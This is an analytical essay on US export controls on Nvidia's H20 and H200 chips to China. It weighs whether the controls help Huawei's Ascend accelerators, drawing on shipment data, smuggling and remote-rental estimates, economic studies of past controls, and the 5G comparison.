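Trump said in December 2025 that H200 sales would help American companies stay ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Demand has shifted when the rules changed. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after the H20 controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In the first half of 2026, shipments in China of graphics processors, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes, fell by 26%, while shipments of other accelerators, including the Ascend, rose by nearly 80%, according to IDC data reported by Baptista and Pan.

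These figures are consistent with both sides' arguments. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will take whatever Huawei can make, and Huawei's shipments will rise as its factories and memory supply allow. To show displacement, we would need evidence that Huawei left Ascend chips unsold or unmade while Nvidia's were on sale, which shipment counts cannot provide.

The case for selling American chips is stronger for chips that run finished models. Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses a slower memory that Chinese factories can probably supply in bulk, so Huawei may be able to adjust production to match orders. The 950PR accounts for about 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, and American chips for the same work would compete with it directly. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that the export rules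 allow, for more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost three times the $12 billion Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. If those cards arrive, they could take a lot of business from the 950PR.

Chinese companies want the H200 largely for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest and the memory they need is scarcest. The H200 would therefore probably have displaced almost no Chinese chips in 2026, and the weaker American chips that critics worry about less would probably have displaced more.

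### What happened to the H20

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). They still wanted more when the requirement came. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it wrote down $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

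When Washington relented in July, Nvidia restarted production at TSMC because Chinese companies were very interested. But that summer China's internet regulator informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders and summoned Nvidia's managers over alleged security problems, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, which cites the Financial Times.

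Chinese officials then issued stricter instructions, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. In August they told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers, and in September they barred some technology companies from buying the H20. By November, guidance reported by Reuters required new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

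According to VectorShift, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, about 1% of what it sold in the quarter when the American licence requirement began. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and an increasingly competitive Chinese market, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

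The government's instructions probably caused most of the 99% fall, because Chinese chips can hardly have improved enough in six months to explain it. If competition was the main cause instead, Chinese chips had replaced the H20, as the argument for selling American chips implies.

### What happened to the H200

After Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, officials from two Chinese government bodies met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted and why, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing considered making every buyer explain why Chinese chips would not meet its needs, Patria.cz reported. Another proposal, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), would have required buyers to purchase a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 order, so every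 import would also have brought an order to a Chinese chipmaker.

Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February 2026 and to open new production capacity in the spring. But it left data-centre computing revenue from China out of its forecasts to investors in early 2026 and again in August. By May about ten companies had American clearance but no chips. Small batches then began to arrive, but they accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

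In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to run finished models mainly on Chinese chips. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, CNA reported.

Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself. Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. In the quarter that had just ended, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused to take delivery of H200s even before the halt, according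 to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, because it comes to only $4,000 per chip. The much weaker H20 sold for about $12,000, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stock as sold, or the two people who described it to Reuters may have overstated its size. If the stock was smaller, the gain to China and the possible loss to Huawei in the worked example shrink in proportion.

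### If Beijing decides what enters

The number of H200s that legally reach China is the smallest of three quantities: what Chinese companies want, what Washington licenses and what Beijing admits. Applications covered 3.4 million H200-class chips, Washington approved about 880,000, and Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000. Until Nvidia stopped shipping, Beijing's limit was by far the tightest, so extra American licences would have changed almost nothing.

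If Beijing wants to protect Huawei, it will also admit American chips where Chinese ones fall short and refuse them where Huawei could have made the sale. The July terms did this by reserving the H200 for training. If 200,000 had entered on those terms, China would have gained the equivalent of 23% of Huawei's annual output, and Huawei would have lost very little.

Beijing has the most reason to block sales large enough to take Huawei's customers, which is a serious problem for Huang's argument. Huang came close to admitting this in September 2025, after the H20 ban, when he said Nvidia could serve a market only "if the country wants us to be", as PC Gamer reported.

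Beijing could, however, change its mind about imports in a year of severe shortage. If American licences were still available, it could then let in a large number of chips, nearly all of which would add to China's computing power, and block imports again once Huawei had caught up.

Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing's caution supports their view of Huawei. If officials thought the H200s would only add computing power, they would have little reason to leave so many in storage. Xu offered another explanation in September. According to ServerNews, he said that Chinese accelerators are weaker than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed, and that his compatriots do not accept outsiders deciding whether China gets a product. Beijing may therefore be refusing the chips to avoid depending on Washington, even if buying them would not reduce Huawei's Ascend sales this year.

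### The American computing power China already uses

Chinese companies use far more American computing power than legal chip sales to China provide. Besides the H20s, they use chips smuggled into China and rent others in data centres abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It combined an estimate of about 530,000, based on reported cases of chips going missing on the way to legitimate customers, with one of about 700,000, based on the number and size of sellers inside China. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly reported cases add up to almost 300,000, though prosecutors have not proved most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China.

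Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The best-known suspected smuggling case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company formerly led by Alice Huang, which rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. Reporting cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors,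 about 50,000 more than Nvidia had recorded at Megaspeed's sites. The missing processors would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them in 2025, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

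Rented chips provide even more. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research puts their share of Chinese computing power at 30%. The Institute for Progress expected a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth, though in April ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third. The estimates differ more on China's total computing power than on how much it rents, which is about 1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

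| Source of American computing power | H100-equivalents | Period | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought legally | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | up to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million to 1.2 million | late 2026 | Institute for Progress, ChinaTalk |

Together these come to about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei will make in 2026. The total leaves out weakened Nvidia chips that China bought before the H20, anything smuggled in 2026 and the few H200s that Beijing let in.

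Rented chips are especially useful for training because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. China can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

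About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. To build more capacity of their own, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power China rents, and they would not have needed Beijing's permission because they would have stayed outside China.

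The remote access rule could therefore do more than the H200 licences to change the balance between Nvidia and Huawei. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops sets China's supply for advanced training back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule's effect depends heavily on its exemption for recommendation systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and the Bureau has to decide which of that company's work counts as recommending videos.

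If officials enforce the rule strictly, the queue for Chinese chips will grow. Chinese companies would have to seek from domestic suppliers the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress had expected them to add by renting in 2027. Huawei already cannot fill its orders. An H200 sold to China in 2027 would then be even less likely to replace an Ascend than one sold in 2026.

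### Testing Huang's claim of a zero share

Huang's figure for the spring of 2026 was zero, down from what he said was about 95% before the controls, while IDC's figure for the first half of the year was 34%. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese chips to take almost 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, leaving little more than 10% for all foreign suppliers. That forecast does not count cheaper chips (TrendForce, 2026).

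Huang was nearly right at the time, counting only licensed sales of advanced chips. No H200s had arrived by May, and Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre computing revenue from China. By autumn he was wrong even by that measure, since Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of such sales in a single quarter.

Most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's count must then be of other kinds. Smuggling can explain only part of the total, because Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2025, an average of 140,000 per half-year. The rest may be H20s and weaker cards.

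Nvidia's share of computing power depends heavily on the mix of its chips, which IDC does not give. If all 678,000 were H20s, their computing power would equal that of about 100,000 H100s, against roughly 340,000 for the chips Huawei shipped in the same six months. If instead 140,000 were smuggled chips as powerful as the average chip smuggled in 2025, and the rest were H20s, the total would be about 320,000, nearly as much as Huawei's.

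The chips already in China weaken Huang's claim. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips but not rented ones. H20s and smuggled chips made up almost half of that total. Nvidia had lost most of its legal sales, but Huawei's customers were still comparing Ascends with American chips that they owned, rented or could buy at a high price.

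## Whether restrictions slow or speed up Chinese production

Over several years Chinese companies can build factories, train engineers and raise yields, so a customer that Nvidia loses in 2026 could help Huawei make more chips in 2029. Huang's case depends on this long-term effect, because for now Huawei sells nearly everything it can make whether or not Nvidia competes. His opponents reply that having more customers cannot make up for the machines and memory that Washington withholds. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls, so all the evidence comes from comparisons, such as with China's own past, companies that a rule missed, or an earlier ban.

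### How controls could raise or lower output

Chip controls could speed up domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign chips by Chinese ones in China, mainly by guaranteeing customers for Chinese chipmakers. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so its owner has to guess whether the buyers will still be there. Suppose a plant costs $3 billion and would earn $1 billion a year for five years if American chips stay out of China, but half as much if Nvidia comes back and prices fall. The owner would make $2 billion in the first case and lose $500 million in the second. On average, the plant is profitable if the chance of Nvidia's return is below 80%.

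The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a revocable licence would do little to discourage Chinese investors. After the reversals of 2025, probably few of them thought Nvidia's return was that certain. Beijing can also reassure them, as it did when it told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. American sales would slow investment in Chinese factories only if both governments seemed likely to allow those sales for years.

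Scarcity also lets Huawei charge more, and it can spend the profit on its next design or on its suppliers' plants. But Huawei already had ample income from other businesses. Its latest annual revenue was $126 billion, according to ChinaTechNews, and the $12 billion it expects from AI chips in 2026 is less than a tenth of that. Extra orders matter more to a company like Cambricon, which has no phone or network business to support it when chip sales are low.

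Controls also give Chinese officials a reason to spend more on chips. They force developers to work with Chinese software, which improves with use, as DeepSeek's work on the Ascend 950DT showed. Manufacturing also improves with practice. Engineers raise yields by making wafers and finding out why dies fail, and a company can afford this only if somebody buys the early output at a price that covers the failures.

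Equipment and memory controls slow Chinese production. For example, they force SMIC to use extra printing passes. A machine that can expose 6,000 wafers a day in one pass finishes only 1,500 when each wafer needs four. SMIC can make up the loss by buying four times as many of the older machines, so profits from Ascend still turn into more chips as long as ASML is allowed to sell it those machines. The MATCH Act's ban on immersion lithography machines would stop those sales.

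Equipment controls also stimulate Chinese production, though, because they guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers just as chip controls do for Huawei. Global Times reported that NAURA, a Beijing company, already offers etching and deposition tools. But this effect takes longer, because a toolmaker has to build a better etching machine, a chip factory has to make chips with it, and a packaging plant has to package them before China gets more accelerators.

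### Market share and total output

Huang points to Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market, and his opponents point to how little computing power Huawei produces. Both can be right, because a company's share also depends on what its competitors sell. Suppose Chinese buyers get 2 million H100-equivalents in one year, 1.2 million from Nvidia and 800,000 from Chinese makers. The next year, the US government cuts Nvidia's sales to 100,000, and the Chinese makers raise their output by a quarter, to 1 million. The Chinese makers' share rises from 40% to 91%, while the total computing power sold falls by 45%.

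The same effect is smaller in IDC's shipment counts for the first half of 2026. If Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million chips, as it had a year earlier, and everyone else's shipments had stayed the same, Huawei's share would have been between 22% and 23% instead of 28%. Nvidia's retreat therefore accounts for about a fifth of Huawei's share, and the rest reflects chips that Huawei delivered.

Bernstein forecasts that Nvidia will lose 32 points of market share in 2026 and Huawei will gain ten, so most of the share Nvidia loses would go to other suppliers. Each company had roughly 40% in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews.

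Whether market share or total output matters depends on the concern. A high Huawei share means that Chinese developers learn CANN instead of CUDA, even if chips are scarce. Total output limits how many large models they can train.

### Industrial policy before and after 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted exports of AI accelerators. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for bringing the country's chip industry to the world's leading level by 2030. That September the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from May 2015, set targets for Chinese companies to supply 40% of the core components and basic materials used by the country's manufacturers by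 2020, and 70% by 2025.

China's state chip fund then raised more money with each round. The second round, in October 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), nineteen months after the first general controls on AI chips. The timing fits the idea that American restrictions led Beijing to spend more, but it fits almost as well with the idea that Beijing had always meant to keep funding the industry and had a larger economy to draw on each time.

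Huang can also use these dates to argue that state money had achieved little in AI chips by 2022. By his account, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, eight years after the fund began. Chinese internet companies had been free to choose Huawei's chips but mostly had not. Nvidia's share collapsed only after Washington restricted its chips and, later, Beijing told companies to stop buying them.

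Comparing the years before and after 2022 is seriously flawed, however, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls, and companies worldwide began to buy far more AI chips. Chinese demand would have risen sharply without any controls, and Nvidia could not have filled all of it, so Huawei would have gained some of its post-2022 customers anyway.

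Recent spending has the same problem. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Alibaba's rose by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. These sums pay for buildings, power, and both foreign and Chinese chips. American and European companies, which were not under such controls, also raised their spending.

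Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% in 2026, and Cambricon's more than doubled in the first half. Higher prices account for some of this growth, so the number of chips grew by less than revenue. Factory capacity has grown more slowly than orders. SMIC's total capacity rose by about 10% in the year to September 2026, according to Global Times, though its advanced lines may have grown faster than its older ones.

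### What the equipment and memory controls have held back

SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. TSMC began using such machines in volume production in 2019. SMIC kept using older machines, and in 2022 analysts found a 7-nanometre chip from its factories. In August 2023 Huawei put another in its Mate 60 phone. This surprised people who had expected the controls to stop SMIC before it reached 7 nanometres.

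Progress since then has been slow. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030 and thinks China will probably not produce its own advanced lithography machines until after then. If so, a ban that began in 2019 will have been effective for more than a decade, which would be strong evidence that withholding a machine can slow an industry.

It is harder to say how much further ahead SMIC would be if it could buy extreme ultraviolet machines. Intel and Samsung could buy all they wanted, and both fell behind TSMC. An unrestricted SMIC would probably have trailed TSMC too, though perhaps by less. The gap between SMIC and TSMC therefore overstates the ban's effect.

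The HBM controls allow a clearer before-and-after comparison. Until December 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy Korean HBM, and they built up a large stockpile. When it runs out, their legal supply will come from CXMT and XMC and will be far smaller than the supply from Korea was.

The ban on Korean HBM has given CXMT a market. In the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT's HBM production grows twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. That growth would fit Huang's argument, although the cause here is a memory control and not a ban on finished accelerators. But the ban did not start China's HBM effort. XMC began building its HBM line in early 2024, months before the rule, though its managers may have expected it.

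Selling H200s would have changed little of this, because CXMT would still have had a strong reason to make HBM for Chinese accelerator makers that could not buy it from Korea.

### Studies of companies under export controls

Economists have tried to measure the effect of controls by comparing companies that a rule affected with similar companies that it didn't. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an American rule from June 2007 that required exporters to get a licence when they knew, or should have known, that certain goods with both civilian and military uses would go to military users in China. The Commerce Department first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after reviewing how useful each was to a military, how much of it American companies exported and whether other countries sold it.

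The economists used a method called difference-in-differences to compare Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 remaining products with companies that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. Suppose companies in both groups spent 10 million yuan on research before 2007, and afterwards those affected by the rule spent 18 million and the others 13 million. The economists would attribute the extra 5 million to the rule, and the 3 million that both groups added to other causes, such as China's rapid growth.

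Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the whole world, so other foreign sellers filled only part of the gap. The companies then spent 49.1% more on research, filed 41.3% more patent applications and had 30.4% more active inventors. The increases grew over time. They came mainly from companies not owned by the state, which suggests that government orders were not the main cause.

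The companies' Chinese suppliers responded even more sharply. Their patent applications related to the restricted products rose by 361%, while their other applications did not rise significantly. In today's dispute, Alibaba and Tencent are the importers, and Huawei and Cambricon are the suppliers. On this evidence, a ban on American accelerators should lead Chinese companies to do much more research on accelerators.

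This is the best statistical support for Huang's argument, but it has limits that matter for chips. American officials kept the goods with the clearest military use on the list, and Beijing may already have been favouring those technologies. The economists accounted for the companies' earlier growth and research, but these may not capture every difference between them. A patent application is also only an early step towards a product, and Chinese local governments were subsidising applications in those years. If the companies hired inventors away from others, the figures overstate the country's overall gain.

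The biggest difference is that the 2007 rule restricted a list of goods, but Chinese suppliers could still buy most of the machines they needed to make substitutes. Since 2022 Washington has restricted both accelerators and chipmaking machines, and it later added memory. More research can produce a better Ascend design, but Huawei still has to find a manufacturer for it.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked mostly at American companies in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They matched the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from three American export control lists with data on who supplies whom. They then compared American companies that supplied listed Chinese customers with companies of similar size in the same industry that did not.

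American suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as Washington intended. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on. That caution leaves Chinese suppliers a larger market. Nvidia was similarly cautious in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, even though the new rule allowed some sales there.

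The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign ones that the controls did not cover. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to Chinese buyers until the Dutch government restricted it several years later. So the controls at first sent some business to Europe and Asia and only some to Chinese companies. Chinese buyers of advanced accelerators have fewer foreign alternatives, since Nvidia and AMD are both American.

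The American suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% on average after a customer went on a list, a loss of $857 million for each company and $130 billion in all. The companies also lost revenue and cut jobs, and over the next three years they did not replace their Chinese customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The study cannot show whether the Chinese companies found products as good as those they lost, because it counts business relationships and does not measure quality. Its data also end in 2023, before most of the events in the Huawei dispute.

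Commentators read the New York paper in opposite ways. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cited it alongside a study that found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more "high-quality innovations". CEPA concluded that American pressure was speeding up Chinese innovation while costing American companies the revenue they need to stay ahead. The New York paper only partly supports the claim about American companies, because the affected suppliers did not significantly cut their capital expenditure.

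CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the paper's economists, accepts that the controls reduce American companies' sales. It argues that the measure to watch is those companies' position relative to foreign competitors, and that the greater danger is foreign companies undercutting the controls and helping China reach the frontier sooner. The ASML example supports this argument. It also means that equipment controls work as intended only if allies join in, which the MATCH Act tries to force them to do.

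Restrictions may also reduce the knowledge that reaches China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) used patent records to compare technology fields covered by American restrictions with fields that were not. American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the restricted fields, while Chinese applicants and those from other countries did not file significantly fewer. Patents explain inventions publicly, so fewer American filings may leave Chinese engineers with less to learn from, though American companies can also file less because they expect to sell less. The study also suggests that Chinese companies that depended on the American market lost some of their incentive to innovate, which works against the stimulus that Liu and colleagues found.

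### Intel's refusal and the Chinese supercomputers of 2015 and 2016

Advocates of chip sales often cite an earlier case that resembles this one. In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer, using 80,000 Intel processors, and its operators planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university that built it and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying they were involved in nuclear weapons work. Intel could not get a licence to supply them.

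In June 2016, sixteen months after the ban, a new Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer. It did 93 quadrillion calculations a second on the standard test, almost three times as many as Tianhe-2, China's fastest computer with Intel chips. The TaihuLight's 40,960 processors were designed in China.

The ban cannot have produced the TaihuLight, however. Designing a processor and building a machine around it takes longer than sixteen months, and the group behind it had already used an earlier Chinese processor of the same family in a supercomputer in 2011. Tianhe-2's university did respond to the ban, by designing an accelerator to replace Intel's in the machine's upgrade. The upgraded machine reached about 61 quadrillion calculations a second in 2018, roughly three years later than planned and well short of the 100 quadrillion its builders had aimed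 for. In this case the ban caused a delay and then a domestic substitute that was not as good.

TaihuLight also had a familiar weakness, slow memory. It was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a second test, which depends heavily on memory speed. Chinese designers could put a great deal of computing power on a chip but could not supply it with data fast enough.

The comparison with Sunway fails on scale. A government can buy 40,960 processors for one prestigious machine whatever they cost, but Huawei has to make more than a million accelerators a year and sell them to companies that watch their costs. The Sunway processors never became a commercial rival to Intel's. But Huawei has paying customers such as DeepSeek who help improve its products, while a supercomputing centre has far fewer users.

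### The remote access rule as a test

The rule of November 2026 is a chance to watch the process from the start, because it threatens computing power that Chinese companies were already using. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule also leaves chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI processor. Chinese designers who have chips made abroad may find it harder to do so and turn to SMIC, where Huawei and Cambricon already compete for production capacity. The rule would then increase demand for Chinese accelerators and lengthen the queue at SMIC to make them.

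Tencent's executives distinguished running models from training them. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, told analysts on 18 November that he saw no impact on the cloud business, because it mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, Ganglani reported. This is a change from 2025, when Tencent said a chip shortage was holding back its cloud growth. Martin Lau, the president, predicted that besides delaying Hunyuan, the controls would "speed up" China's chip industry, since all Chinese companies would have to rely on it.

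Lau's two predictions agree with the rest of the evidence, but they are not measurements. Tencent's shares had fallen the day before the call, and its executives had good reason to reassure investors about revenue.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on a call that the company was already training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and other Chinese makers to provide more of the chips that run finished models. Accounts of the call differ on how ready T-Head is. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that its current chips can fully support training even for ultra-large models, while Yicai Global reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027.

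Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu also had a reason to praise its chips. That makes his less flattering remarks more informative. He said that computing power in China might be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and that Alibaba might lower both its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and its capital spending, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. He forecast cloud revenue growth of 30% to 45% in the next financial year and more than 50% in 2028. Alibaba could therefore end up with mostly Chinese chips and less computing power than it had planned.

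Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, rents computing power for training, preferably abroad. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot loses access to foreign capacity completely, it expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more. Capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, the person said. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would have been due around January 2027 and might now arrive in mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

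A company that had mostly avoided Chinese chips is now approaching Chinese chipmakers, as Huang would have predicted. But it tried Europe first, and it will have to wait behind other buyers for the Chinese chips.

The delays also come from American AI companies getting better at stopping Chinese ones from distilling their models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards, according to one of Reuters' sources. The new rule could push the release into 2027. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that the safeguards mainly slow the refinement of existing models, while the loss of rented chips will hit the long training runs behind new flagship models. If Chan is right, most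 of the delays so far come from the safeguards, and those from the rule will appear during 2027.

Z.AI also found a way to use fewer chips. In late November it released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large. The chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently, though American companies can copy their methods and apply them to many more chips.

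Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs, Lin reported. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend on foreign data centres more than other Chinese developers do, which seems at odds with Wu's confidence. Chan suggests that a leading language model trained by a Chinese company entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence than anything executives tell investors. Even that would not show that the rule was responsible. The rule appeared only three days before Wu spoke, so the T-Head chips he expects to reach mass production in 2027 and 2028 must have been in development well before it.

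If Wu is right, the shortage will be worst in 2027 and 2028 and will ease as Chinese supply grows. The three to five years that Amodei cares about most, counted from September 2026, end between 2029 and 2031. The restrictions would therefore have the most effect in the first half of that period, and Chinese chips would begin to reduce the shortage before it ended.

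## Whether Huawei could take markets outside China

Huang argues that a Huawei strengthened by Chinese customers would sell its accelerators to the rest of the world, as it once sold 5G equipment. In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu said the company had no plan to expand internationally "in a fully-fledged way" because it could not meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei does supply small volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, which he did not name. He also conceded that Huawei would probably not look like a threat to Nvidia outside China for some time, ServerNews reported.

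Nvidia had told the American government something different in a report it wrote before Trump approved the H200. In the report, which The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's stock of chips and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia gave no date for this and did not compare Huawei's chips with its own, and the warning was wrong as a forecast for 2026.

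### The comparison with 5G

When countries began building 5G networks in 2019, Huawei's equipment was at least as good as that of its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, and it had roughly 30% of the world market for telecoms equipment. In AI chips it is now far behind, although McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Ascend chip Huawei designed in 2019 was, on paper, the most powerful in the world. TSMC made that chip, and until September 2020 it also made the processors for Huawei's 5G base stations. Huawei therefore won its place in 5G when it had access to the world's best chip factory, which it no longer has.

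Huawei could also produce 5G equipment in bulk. In February 2020 it said it had signed 91 commercial 5G contracts, 47 of them in Europe, and had shipped more than 600,000 antenna units. At the same time it was supplying China's own network, the largest in the world. With accelerators it has to choose between buyers at home and abroad, because Chinese companies already wait more than a year for them and any exports would lengthen the shortage. McGuire thought it unrealistic that Huawei would soon compete globally with American companies on an equal footing. He assumed it would make 600,000 Ascends in 2026, less than half of what Epoch AI now expects. Nvidia's lead in total computing power is still within the range he gave, 10 to 100 times.

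Huawei often undercut its rivals on 5G equipment, and state banks helped its customers pay. In 2004 the China Development Bank agreed to lend those customers up to $10 billion, and it later raised the limit to $30 billion. Beijing could finance AI data centres in the same way, but the loans would not increase the supply of chips. Huawei has also been raising its prices. Foreign governments have to outbid Chinese companies for the same chips, so they won't get a discount unless Beijing orders Huawei to accept a lower price.

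The expense of switching suppliers favoured Huawei in 5G. Early 5G networks ran on top of an operator's existing 4G equipment, so an operator with Huawei's 4G equipment usually had to buy Huawei's 5G equipment or replace what it had. When Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, the government expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay the network by two to three years. In AI chips, the difficulty of leaving CUDA now protects Nvidia outside China. Accelerators also become obsolete within a few years, so a country that chose Ascend in 2026 could switch to Nvidia around 2030, though its programmers would have to learn CUDA.

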